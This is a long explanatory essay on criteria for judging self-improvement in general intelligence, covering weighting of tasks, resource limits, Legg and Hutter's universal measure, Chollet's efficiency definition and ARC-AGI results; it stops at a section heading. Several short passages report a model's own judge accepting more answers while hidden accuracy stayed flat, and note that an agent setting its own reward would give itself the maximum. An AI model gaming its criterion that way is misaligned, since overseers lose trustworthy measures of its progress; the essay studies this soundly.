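# Criteria of improvement for general intelligence: external tests and measures built into learning systems

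## What a criterion of improvement must specify

A self-improving system is a program that proposes changes to itself and keeps some of them. To choose which to keep, it needs an improvement criterion, a rule that compares the versions before and after a change and picks the better one. This rule is easy to write for a program with a single job. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists shorter running time, lower memory use and fewer errors as improvements. When a program is meant to be generally intelligent, the same change may help with one kind of problem and hurt with another, in which case someone has to decide what "better" means.

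The simplest proposal is a loop that the author of a blog on self-improving programs described in August 2007:

1. Start with a program that prints random symbols (the "seed") and measure its intelligence.
2. Read the output of the best program so far as a batch of new programs.
3. Measure those as well, and feed their scores back to the program that wrote them.
4. Whenever one of them beats the record, let it write the next batch.

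The measure supplies all the knowledge in this loop, since the first program is random and only the score separates good descendants from bad ones. The blogger didn't propose a test, but remarked that a reasonably fast one would be very useful and warned that too simple a test would breed a program good at that test and nothing else. In step 4, the highest scorer writes the next programs, so the loop also works only if doing well on the test goes along with writing good programs.

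### Five choices inside one number

Anyone who wants to run the loop has to settle five things:

1. which tasks count;
2. how much weight each task gets;
3. what resources (time, computation, memory) each version may use;
4. after how long the examiner reads the result;
5. how large a difference has to be before it counts as real.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls a program *q* a strict improvement over *p* if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), where *J* is a function that scores programs. The first four choices are part of defining *J*, and the fifth concerns how well anyone can estimate it. Formal definitions of intelligence settle some of these choices with an equation. Requiring a proof of improvement doesn't avoid the choices, because the proof has to be about a particular *J*.

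Changing only the weights given to different kinds of task can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three kinds of task, and system B scores 0.6 on each. With equal weights, B wins by 0.60 to 0.57. With weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter, A wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the second and third kinds share the remaining weight equally, the ranking switches when the first kind carries 40% of the total. The weights could not reverse the ranking if one system were at least as good as the other at everything, but Yampolskiy thinks this never happens, because every change trades a gain in some areas for a loss in others. He asks how one would rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker.

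*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores language models in ten cognitive domains worth 10% each. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten, and its total is 57% against GPT-4's 27%. The size of the improvement, however, depends on how the domain scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies other kinds of average to essentially the same scores. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the arithmetic mean rises from 27 to 58 (a point above the original total) and the geometric mean from 0 to 16. The harmonic mean stays at 0, because GPT-5 still scores zero for storing long-term memories and a single zero is enough to pull a harmonic mean down to about zero. The geometric mean of 16 also depends on how that zero is handled. The true geometric mean of a list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with 10⁻⁶; with 10⁻³, the same scores would give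 about 31.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat very different failures as interchangeable, even though they look neutral. If each ability is worth 10 points, a system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points for those two abilities, the same as a system that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on processing speed gets for its two. He argues that a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence, while a slow system doesn't.

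Changing the resources allowed can also change how systems rank. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four language models 1,319 grade-school maths problems under different caps on the number of tokens (word fragments) each could write. With a cap of 256, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. With a cap of 1,024, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest of the four, at 92.3%. An answer that reaches the cap counts as wrong, so scores under low caps partly measure brevity, which is worth measuring if short answers are needed.

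Those models are fairly small, but the ranking of the strongest models can also change with the time allowed. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) set 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, then reran six models at fractions of those limits, down to 1/128. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but Fable led 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. Extra time can even change which tasks a single system does best. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that write training data, one agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time went from 45 to 180 minutes, and it did best on a different group of tasks.

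A criterion must also specify when to measure, because a learning system changes as it runs. If one learner scores 60% after an hour and 65% after a hundred hours, while another scores 40% and then 80%, which is better depends on when they are tested. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of time, the curves cross at about 14 hours. A loop that tests every candidate after one hour would always discard the second learner before its advantage appeared. Real learning curves also cross. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares two image-recognition networks and reports that DenseNet121 is significantly better than MobileNetV2 after training on 24 examples and significantly worse after 240.

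A score can also rise by luck. On a fresh set of 100 questions, a system that gets about half of them right will typically score about 5 points above or below its true level, and the measured gap between two such systems will typically be off by about 7. A loop that keeps any change that raises the score will therefore keep nearly half of the changes that have no real effect. The next real improvement then has to beat the lucky score.

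The method of comparison also matters. In the results of Cole and colleagues, Fable leads Astra by 3.7 to 17.1 points when the two models are compared task by task, which removes the effect of some tasks being hard for every model. The models' separate 95% intervals (46.2 to 63.0 for Fable and 36.5 to 51.9 for Astra) include that effect and overlap, which might suggest a tie. The models in second, third and fourth place are within 3 points of each other, so their order means very little.

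*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) is a good example of a criterion that specifies all five elements. A fixed language model drives a simulated robot arm, and only some of the text that the model reads may change. The system runs the old and new texts three times each on the same validation tasks, with the same cap on requests to the model. Every episode counts equally. The system keeps the new text if it passes at least three more episodes and is no less safe, where "unsafe" means that the arm or gripper touched the table. Safety is a condition rather than a weight, so extra passes cannot offset a loss of safety. On 99 episodes from kinds of task that the procedure had not used, the texts it kept passed 18 to 42 more episodes than the original.

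The resource choice affected that result. The robot agent mainly learned to pack its commands into 14 to 26% fewer requests, and the saving did not carry over to the one other language model that Yang and Xu tried. With a generous cap, much of this improvement might not have appeared.

### External tests and built-in criteria

In a comment on the 2007 blog post, a reader objected that an intelligence test administered from outside was the wrong tool. He thought a learning system should start from raw sensory input and select its patterns and algorithms by how well they predict. The disagreement was about whether the criterion belongs outside the system or inside it. To specify its place, one must say who holds the criterion, when someone or something consults it, and whether the system can see or alter it.

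An external test belongs to an examiner, who decides when to run and score it. The result need not affect the system, and ideally the system can neither read the test nor change it. A built-in criterion is a quantity that the learning system computes or receives as it runs and uses each time it decides whether to keep a change. The system necessarily has access to the score, and in some designs it can rewrite the rule that computes the score. A criterion can have features of both kinds. In the 2007 loop, the experimenter owns the test, but the loop uses it at every step and feeds the results back, so it is a built-in criterion for choosing changes.

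The same test can serve as an external test or a built-in criterion, depending on how it is used. A laboratory that runs a hundred programming problems once, on a finished system, is using them as an external test. If it puts those problems inside the learning loop and keeps whatever raises the score, they become a built-in criterion. This can also happen by accident. A researcher who looks at the external score, discards the version that did badly and tries again has started selecting on that score, even though the program never saw the questions.

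*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the two roles the development signal and the audit, and says they should be independent in two ways. The audit's tasks must not have been used to choose changes, and its grader must not share the systematic errors of the grader inside the loop. New tasks scored by the grader inside the loop meet only the first requirement. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported results on tasks that had not been used in any selection.

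### From the child machine to the bootstrap fallacy

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes both kinds of criterion. Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. Because nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, the experimenter would apply an external test: teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the "judgment of the experimenter" in the role of natural selection. The machine would also have a built-in criterion, by which rewards made the behaviour that led up to them more likely and punishments made it less likely. Turing noted that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information conveyed cannot exceed the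 number of them given.

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made the idea of machine self-improvement famous. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, is valid largely because the definition's "every intellectual activity" includes machine design. An actual test covers only a sample of activities and may leave machine design out.

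Good also noticed that a program can score well without having the ability the score is meant to measure. He wrote that a chess program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory", and he suggested shuffling the back-row pieces into one of 1,440 starting positions to make memorised openings useless.

Decades of disappointing attempts then led to an objection, the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out three arguments for this objection. First, no animal improves itself in this way. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, and individual humans don't improve exponentially either. Second, no program had done it. The best-known attempts, Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also rewrote its own rules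 of thumb, both stalled. Third, any system that learns quickly must favour some hypotheses over others, which makes it worse at learning whatever the favoured ones don't cover.

Eurisko could propose changes to itself, but its user supplied much of the criterion for judging them. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the system's practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

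Hall rejects the objection. He separates speed from the ability to learn, since a faster computer running the same program reaches the same ceiling sooner. His main counterexample is the scientific community. Each scientist has a limited memory and fixed ideas, but the community tries out many different biases and shows no apparent upper bound on what it can learn. Copies of a machine that matched a human could emulate such a community. This is a decent reply to the argument from bias, but it is weaker as evidence for improvement without limit, because a process that hasn't yet hit a ceiling may still have one. Science also doesn't work to a fixed criterion, since scientists have revised their standards of success along the way.

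### What the positions disagree about

The first point of dispute is whether the score predicts further improvement. Good's definition implied that it does, and the 2007 loop assumed it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for separate evidence that a change helped, that the gain lasted in the successor, and that a revised improvement mechanism produces better updates than the old one did under comparable conditions. A higher test score can support the first claim without establishing the other two.

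People also disagree about whether a score remains a good measure of ability once it is used to select changes. It may track ability well among systems that nobody tuned to it, but stop doing so after a loop has kept a thousand changes because they raised the score. Chen and colleagues mention a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same.

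A criterion must also specify who will replace it when the system outgrows it. An examiner can write harder questions only while he can still mark the answers, and Yampolskiy describes testing for intelligence above the tester's own level as an unsolved problem. A system could instead revise its own built-in criterion, but it would have to judge the revision by either the old criterion, which it has outgrown, or the new one, whose merit is in doubt.

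## Formal measures of general intelligence and the tests derived from them

Designers of a general test can choose the tasks and their weights by judgement or derive them from a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue for starting with the definition, by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical checks. If passing those checks were the definition, a sequence constructed with a hidden pattern could pass them all and count as random.

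Intelligence tests can be gamed in the same way. A program built from separate routines for number series, shape puzzles and analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless for anything else. Anyone who defines intelligence as a high IQ score has to call that program intelligent, whereas someone with an independent definition can conclude that the test failed and knows what a better test should approximate.

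### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter condense a large collection of expert definitions into one: intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At each step the system sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the system guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a system that learns will change its guess. The examiner doesn't have to explain the task in words, so the same measure can in principle apply to a dog, a person or a chess program.

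The "universal intelligence" of a system π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including environments with chance in them. The terms are:

- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect in environment μ. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so *V* lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas an irregular string of that length usually needs a program about as long as itself.
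- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not add up to a finite total, and the weights have to shrink. Legg and Hutter tie them to simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. If simple environments count for more, a system that tries simple explanations first will earn more reward on average.

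An environment that is complex in this sense can still be easy. For example, one with very intricate observations is trivially easy if it gives full reward whatever the system does.

This equation settles most of the choices involved in defining an improvement criterion. It includes every computable task and weights each by its complexity. Nobody has to choose when to stop measuring, because each environment gives a limited total reward on its own schedule. Legg and Hutter deliberately put no limit on computing resources, since a rat with human-level problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Υ is an exact number, so any increase is an improvement, and chance is a problem only when Υ is estimated from a sample.

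The measure also ranks familiar systems plausibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything in the others. A program that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. Remembering two steps instead of one should raise the score again, as should planning two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter argue for these rankings informally. The one about memory may not hold, because a table with a longer memory takes more experience to fill and so may do worse than the shorter one in environments where a single step is enough.

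AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum possible Υ by construction, but no computer can run it. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
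|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.238 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.113 | 0.038 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.266** | **0.278** |

System B gets the higher weighted score because the simplest environment carries 62% of the total weight. System A does far better in the other two environments and has a much higher unweighted average (0.77 against 0.45). Raising a system's reward by 0.1 in the simplest environment adds as much to its score as raising it by 0.8 in the most complex one.

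*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the measure for giving very high weights to very simple problems. It adds that a highly intelligent being might do worse than less intelligent ones at some levels of complexity. If so, a system could become better at hard work such as designing programs and still have a lower Υ. A partial answer is that complex environments each have almost no weight but are very numerous. Their combined weight depends on the reference machine.

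### Dependence on the reference machine

In a programming language where the shortest programs for the same three environments are 5, 3 and 2 bits long, the weights become 1/32, 1/8 and 1/4, and A scores 0.353 against 0.092 for the other system. Both systems and all three environments behave as before.

Any general-purpose language can simulate any other using a translator program, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator to any Kolmogorov complexity. In this sense Kolmogorov complexity is nearly independent of the language. But the measure uses complexity as an exponent, so each bit of difference changes the weight by a factor of 2. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 3 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 8, and this is enough to turn a narrow defeat into a large victory. A translator of 100 bits, which is a very short program, would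 allow factors of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, work out how bad this can get. (This is the same Hutter, so the objection comes partly from one of the measure's inventors.) They prove that for any version of AIXI there is a reference machine that gives it a score as close to zero as one likes, while other systems score close to 1. The construction is short:

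1. Find the first action that this AIXI takes.
2. Define an environment that pays nothing forever after that action and pays the maximum forever after any other.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg-Hutter intelligence if the reference universal Turing machine is chosen to suit it. On one such machine, a system that does nothing gets a nearly maximal score. The paper concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can say which machines are the right ones.

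In the same paper, Leike and Hutter prove that Yampolskiy's view, that no system is ever at least as good as another at everything, holds for the class of all computable environments. If one system beats another in some environment, they must at some point choose different actions in the same situation. There is then a computable environment that leads both systems to that situation and afterwards rewards only the one that did worse in the first environment. So every improvement makes a system worse in some other environment, and changing the weights given to the environments can always reverse a ranking. But the theorem relies on environments that someone could build purely to punish a particular choice, so it is of limited use for understanding trade-offs among the tasks that people care about.

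One reply is that these reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking can change with the machine, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent systems. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help much, because somebody still has to pick the standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude the contrived machines. One of them makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule for as long as AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet it needs only 10 extra bits to run the original machine.

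Legg and Veness (2011) reply differently in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, proposing that systems practise on sample environments before the test. AIXI would then score well on any reference machine, because it could learn which environments that machine favours. The choice of machine would still affect more limited systems. For example, a reference machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour systems that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would favour systems that are good at logic. Legg and Veness also consider a machine that closely resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in life. This would be a sensible basis for a test, but building such a machine would require a great deal of knowledge about the world and many decisions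 about what to include.

I don't think these replies restore the objectivity that Legg and Hutter claimed for the measure. It can still be used to compare two versions of a system, provided the examiner fixes the reference machine before seeing either. The choice of machine then determines how much each environment counts towards the score, as a table of weights does for the items in an ordinary test.

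The measure also takes rewards as given. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, points out that someone outside has to specify the reward, which might make it arbitrary, and proposes a standard reward instead. Legg and Hutter noted that the system could not be left to set its own reward, because the perfect agent would then always give itself the maximum.

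### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can compute Υ. Finding the shortest program for an environment would mean ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those will never finish running. The sum also has infinitely many terms. A usable test therefore has to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable and run the system in a finite sample of environments.

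The C-test, an early relative of the measure published by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, did this for letter sequences. It uses Leonid Levin's form of complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 (the next letter is m), while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has complexity 14 (the next letter is d). According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. Their main criticism is that the subject only has to watch and predict, and never has to explore or act.

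*Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, describes the design of an interactive "anytime" test. The examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. To suit both very weak and very strong subjects, the test moves to more complex environments when the subject does well and to simpler ones when the subject does badly. It is also meant to work for subjects that think at very different speeds. Rewards can be positive or negative, and the environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns zero on average.

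A group including both authors then gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. As Legg and Veness describe it, each environment had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and the rewards moved around on a fixed random path. The humans did no better than Q-learning. This is much more likely to be due to the test than to reveal something surprising about humans. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people. If so, the test favours one kind of subject even though it is free of human culture.

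Legg and Veness's own test stays closer to the 2007 formula. They generate environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they add an instruction that produces a random value. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being drawn, so the random draw supplies the weights, and the score is the average reward over the sample. They allow each environment 1,000 computing steps per turn and discard programs that exceed the limit. They also run every program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that a system acting at random averages zero.

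They tried six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. From weakest to strongest, the expected order was:

1. random actions;
2. an agent that repeats whichever action has paid best on average and ignores what it observes;
3. the simplest form of Q-learning;
4. a version of Q-learning that also passes credit back to earlier actions;
5. the same method with a learning rate that adjusts itself;
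6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

With 100,000 turns per environment, the scores came out in exactly this order. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn, but the others kept their relative positions. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score. Enlarging the patterns it could learn seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8.

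The results are encouraging, although the evidence is mainly that they agree with what the experimenters already believed about six artificial agents. The experimenters got similar results when they varied the reference machine slightly, such as by using tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. They did not try a very different machine, and they acknowledge that their evidence on this question is a single data point. The sample gives some reassurance that trivial environments do not carry too much weight, since a little under 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer and a significant share had 20 or more.

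Like Cole and colleagues, Legg and Veness compare two systems by running both on the same sampled environments and estimating the difference in their scores directly. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two score variances minus twice the covariance of the scores, so the error shrinks if both systems tend to score poorly in the same environments. With a correlation of 0.8, the error is less than half what it would be with independent samples.

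Gamez (2025) proposes *P*, a measure of intelligence that does not use rewards. He starts from the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. *P* adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for the complexity of the predictions and of the perceived environment. Gamez aims to place humans, animals and AIs on a single ratio scale, so that it would make sense to call one twice as intelligent as another. He tested the algorithm on an agent in a virtual maze and on an agent that predicts time series, and it produced a measurement for each.

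Those two experiments show that the calculation is feasible for small artificial agents. Comparing a person with a language model would be much harder, partly because an examiner would need to know what each was predicting. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that many IQ questions ask people to predict the next item in a series, which helps explain why good predictors score highly, but objects that prediction alone leaves out important aspects of intelligence, such as intelligent behaviour. Someone could predict every move in a game and still choose moves badly. Systems that learn by prediction use it as a training signal, which is a different role from measuring the finished system.

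### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from a different objection. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a particular task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the skill of the finished system doesn't reveal how intelligent it is. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving aside some averaging over possible courses of training, the core of his formula for a single task is

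value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the amount of relevant new information that it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training examples don't reveal, so a system gets more credit for coping with situations unlike those it has practised on.

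Two systems that both reach 80% on a new task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000, would score the same on a test of skill. But if each example counts as one unit of experience, neither system has any relevant prior knowledge and the difficulty is the same, the first system is 1,000 times as intelligent on this task. If the first system's designers had built in knowledge worth 9,990 units, its denominator would also be 10,000, and the two systems would be equally intelligent.

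Legg and Hutter's measure captures some of this, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning, but built-in knowledge still gets full credit. The two definitions differ most clearly on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine answers everything from an enormous table of prepared responses. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent, however it worked, if it really succeeded in a huge range of environments. Chollet's formula counts the table as prior knowledge, which is in the denominator, so the machine's score is very low.

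I think the better definition depends on what one wants to know. Someone who needs a job done cares about what the system can do, while someone who wants to know how it will handle a task it wasn't prepared for has more reason to care about how efficiently it learns.

Chollet's definition gives odd results for a system that improves itself by storing what it learns. Suppose the old version has 90 units of prior knowledge and needs 10 examples to learn a task, while the new version has stored 5 more units and needs only 5 examples. The formula divides by the sum of prior knowledge and examples, which is 100 in both cases, so it shows no improvement. An examiner who counted only the new examples would find that efficiency had doubled. The result depends on whether past learning counts as part of the system or as something it was given.

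Chollet defines his quantities with algorithmic complexity, so his full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is incomputable and needs a reference machine. In practice, nobody can inspect a large language model and measure how much of a puzzle's solution it already contains.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the definition together with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test tries to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them, so that the number of tasks solved reflects how efficiently the solver learns. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so practice on one should help only a little with the next. The rules rely on "core knowledge" that nearly all people have, such as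 objects, counting and simple geometry. The examiners keep some of the tasks secret.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A solver may have to combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. The designers also tried to remove tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple transformations, since this gives a high score without much learning. By then ARC-AGI-1 no longer separated the strongest systems from people very well. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on it in December 2024, using a very large amount of computation.

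ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Both earlier versions gave the solver all the relevant information, but in the games an agent has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the tests, lists the abilities involved as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. People can solve all of the games. Because the games are interactive, an examiner can also observe part of Chollet's denominator by counting the actions an agent takes before it succeeds.

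The scores rose very quickly in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in results released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden tasks and reports that it earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system near the top, which did well on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a far cheaper system, a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

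| Test | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Vakde's small model | 44% | public tasks, 67 cents |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Vakde's small model | 7% | same approach |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Frieder's system | 87.22% | public leaderboard, four graphics cards for 12 hours |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Chen's system | 91.25% | hidden tasks, offline |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | winner of the 2026 competition |
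| ARC-AGI-3 | Frieder's system | 75.56% | public leaderboard, one graphics card for 9 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | special set-up ("provider adapter") |

These figures don't form a single ranking, because the sets of tasks and the resources differ.

### Whether high ARC scores show efficient learning

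The number of actions is the best evidence that they do. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The model turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. This is close to meeting Chollet's definition, because the model learned new games from little experience within each one. Greater efficiency also went with higher scores. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning effort and 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort. Thinking more per move let it finish in fewer moves, which made the run cheaper.

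However, the count covers only experience within a game, so it leaves out the enormous amount of earlier training a large language model has had. The core-knowledge rule doesn't address this either, because it limits only the knowledge a puzzle requires, and a solver may have much more. A developer could also train a model on thousands of artificial puzzles in the same style, and the score would not show how much that training helped. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of learning from little data if one excludes language models and methods that use a lot of synthetic data or human design. His own model learns only from the ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and scores far below the leaders. Chollet's formula might still rank it above some of them because it starts with so little prior knowledge, but nobody has measured the leaders' prior knowledge well enough to know.

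Frieder's account shows that a score can reflect much besides a capacity to learn. His system uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the competition's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its guesses about a game's rules and keeps notes on what it has confirmed or ruled out. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games, but it does learn during the test, keeping what it learns in its notes and working context. However, Frieder attributes the high scores to many complementary design and training choices, and through some of them the engineers supplied prior knowledge in Chollet's sense.

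The set-up around a model affects its score at least as much as the difference between many models does. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software kept its earlier reasoning available between requests and condensed long histories. In the standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

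I take the higher scores seriously, because a learner that can't remember what it has worked out is at an obvious disadvantage. But they measure the model together with its memory and other software. Testing an old version in the standard set-up and a new one in the other set-up could show a gain of 37 points even if the model itself had not changed.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Cost is useful to know, but it doesn't measure efficiency as Chollet defines it. If computing became cheaper, a system would look more efficient even if it needed just as many examples as before.

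The range of tasks also limits what the scores can show. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can master these games, but learning to run a laboratory or negotiate a contract requires knowledge that the designers deliberately excluded, and feedback may take months to arrive. An examiner who wants to test such skills has to add other tasks and find a way to combine the scores.

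## Combined test scores and the case against a single scale

An examiner who has no definition of intelligence can still give systems many different tests and check whether those that do well on one usually do well on the others. If they do, a single underlying ability may explain much of the correlation, and the examiner can estimate that ability from all the scores together.

### The common factor in human tests

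People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren's results in different subjects correlated positively, and he attributed the pattern to a general ability, *g*. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, according to Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay that defends the idea of general intelligence. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate only slightly more, at 0.76.

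Spearman's model divides each test score into two parts:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

The loading is the strength of the test's connection to general ability, and the specific part covers everything else, including luck. If all quantities are standardized and the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with equal loadings and a correlation of 0.72 would each have a loading of about 0.85. A pair of equal loadings can fit any single positive correlation, so two tests can't show whether the model is right. With four tests, the model can be checked, because it predicts that the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 equals the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4.

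A factor score has no natural zero or unit, so psychologists take both from a population. They give the test to a large sample of people of similar age, call the average 100 and call one standard deviation 15 points. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample has an IQ of 115. This works well for comparing people, but it is awkward for measuring improvement. If everyone's ability rose equally, the next norming would put the average back at 100. The population of machines is too unstable to norm on, because every new release changes it.

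### The Epoch Capabilities Index

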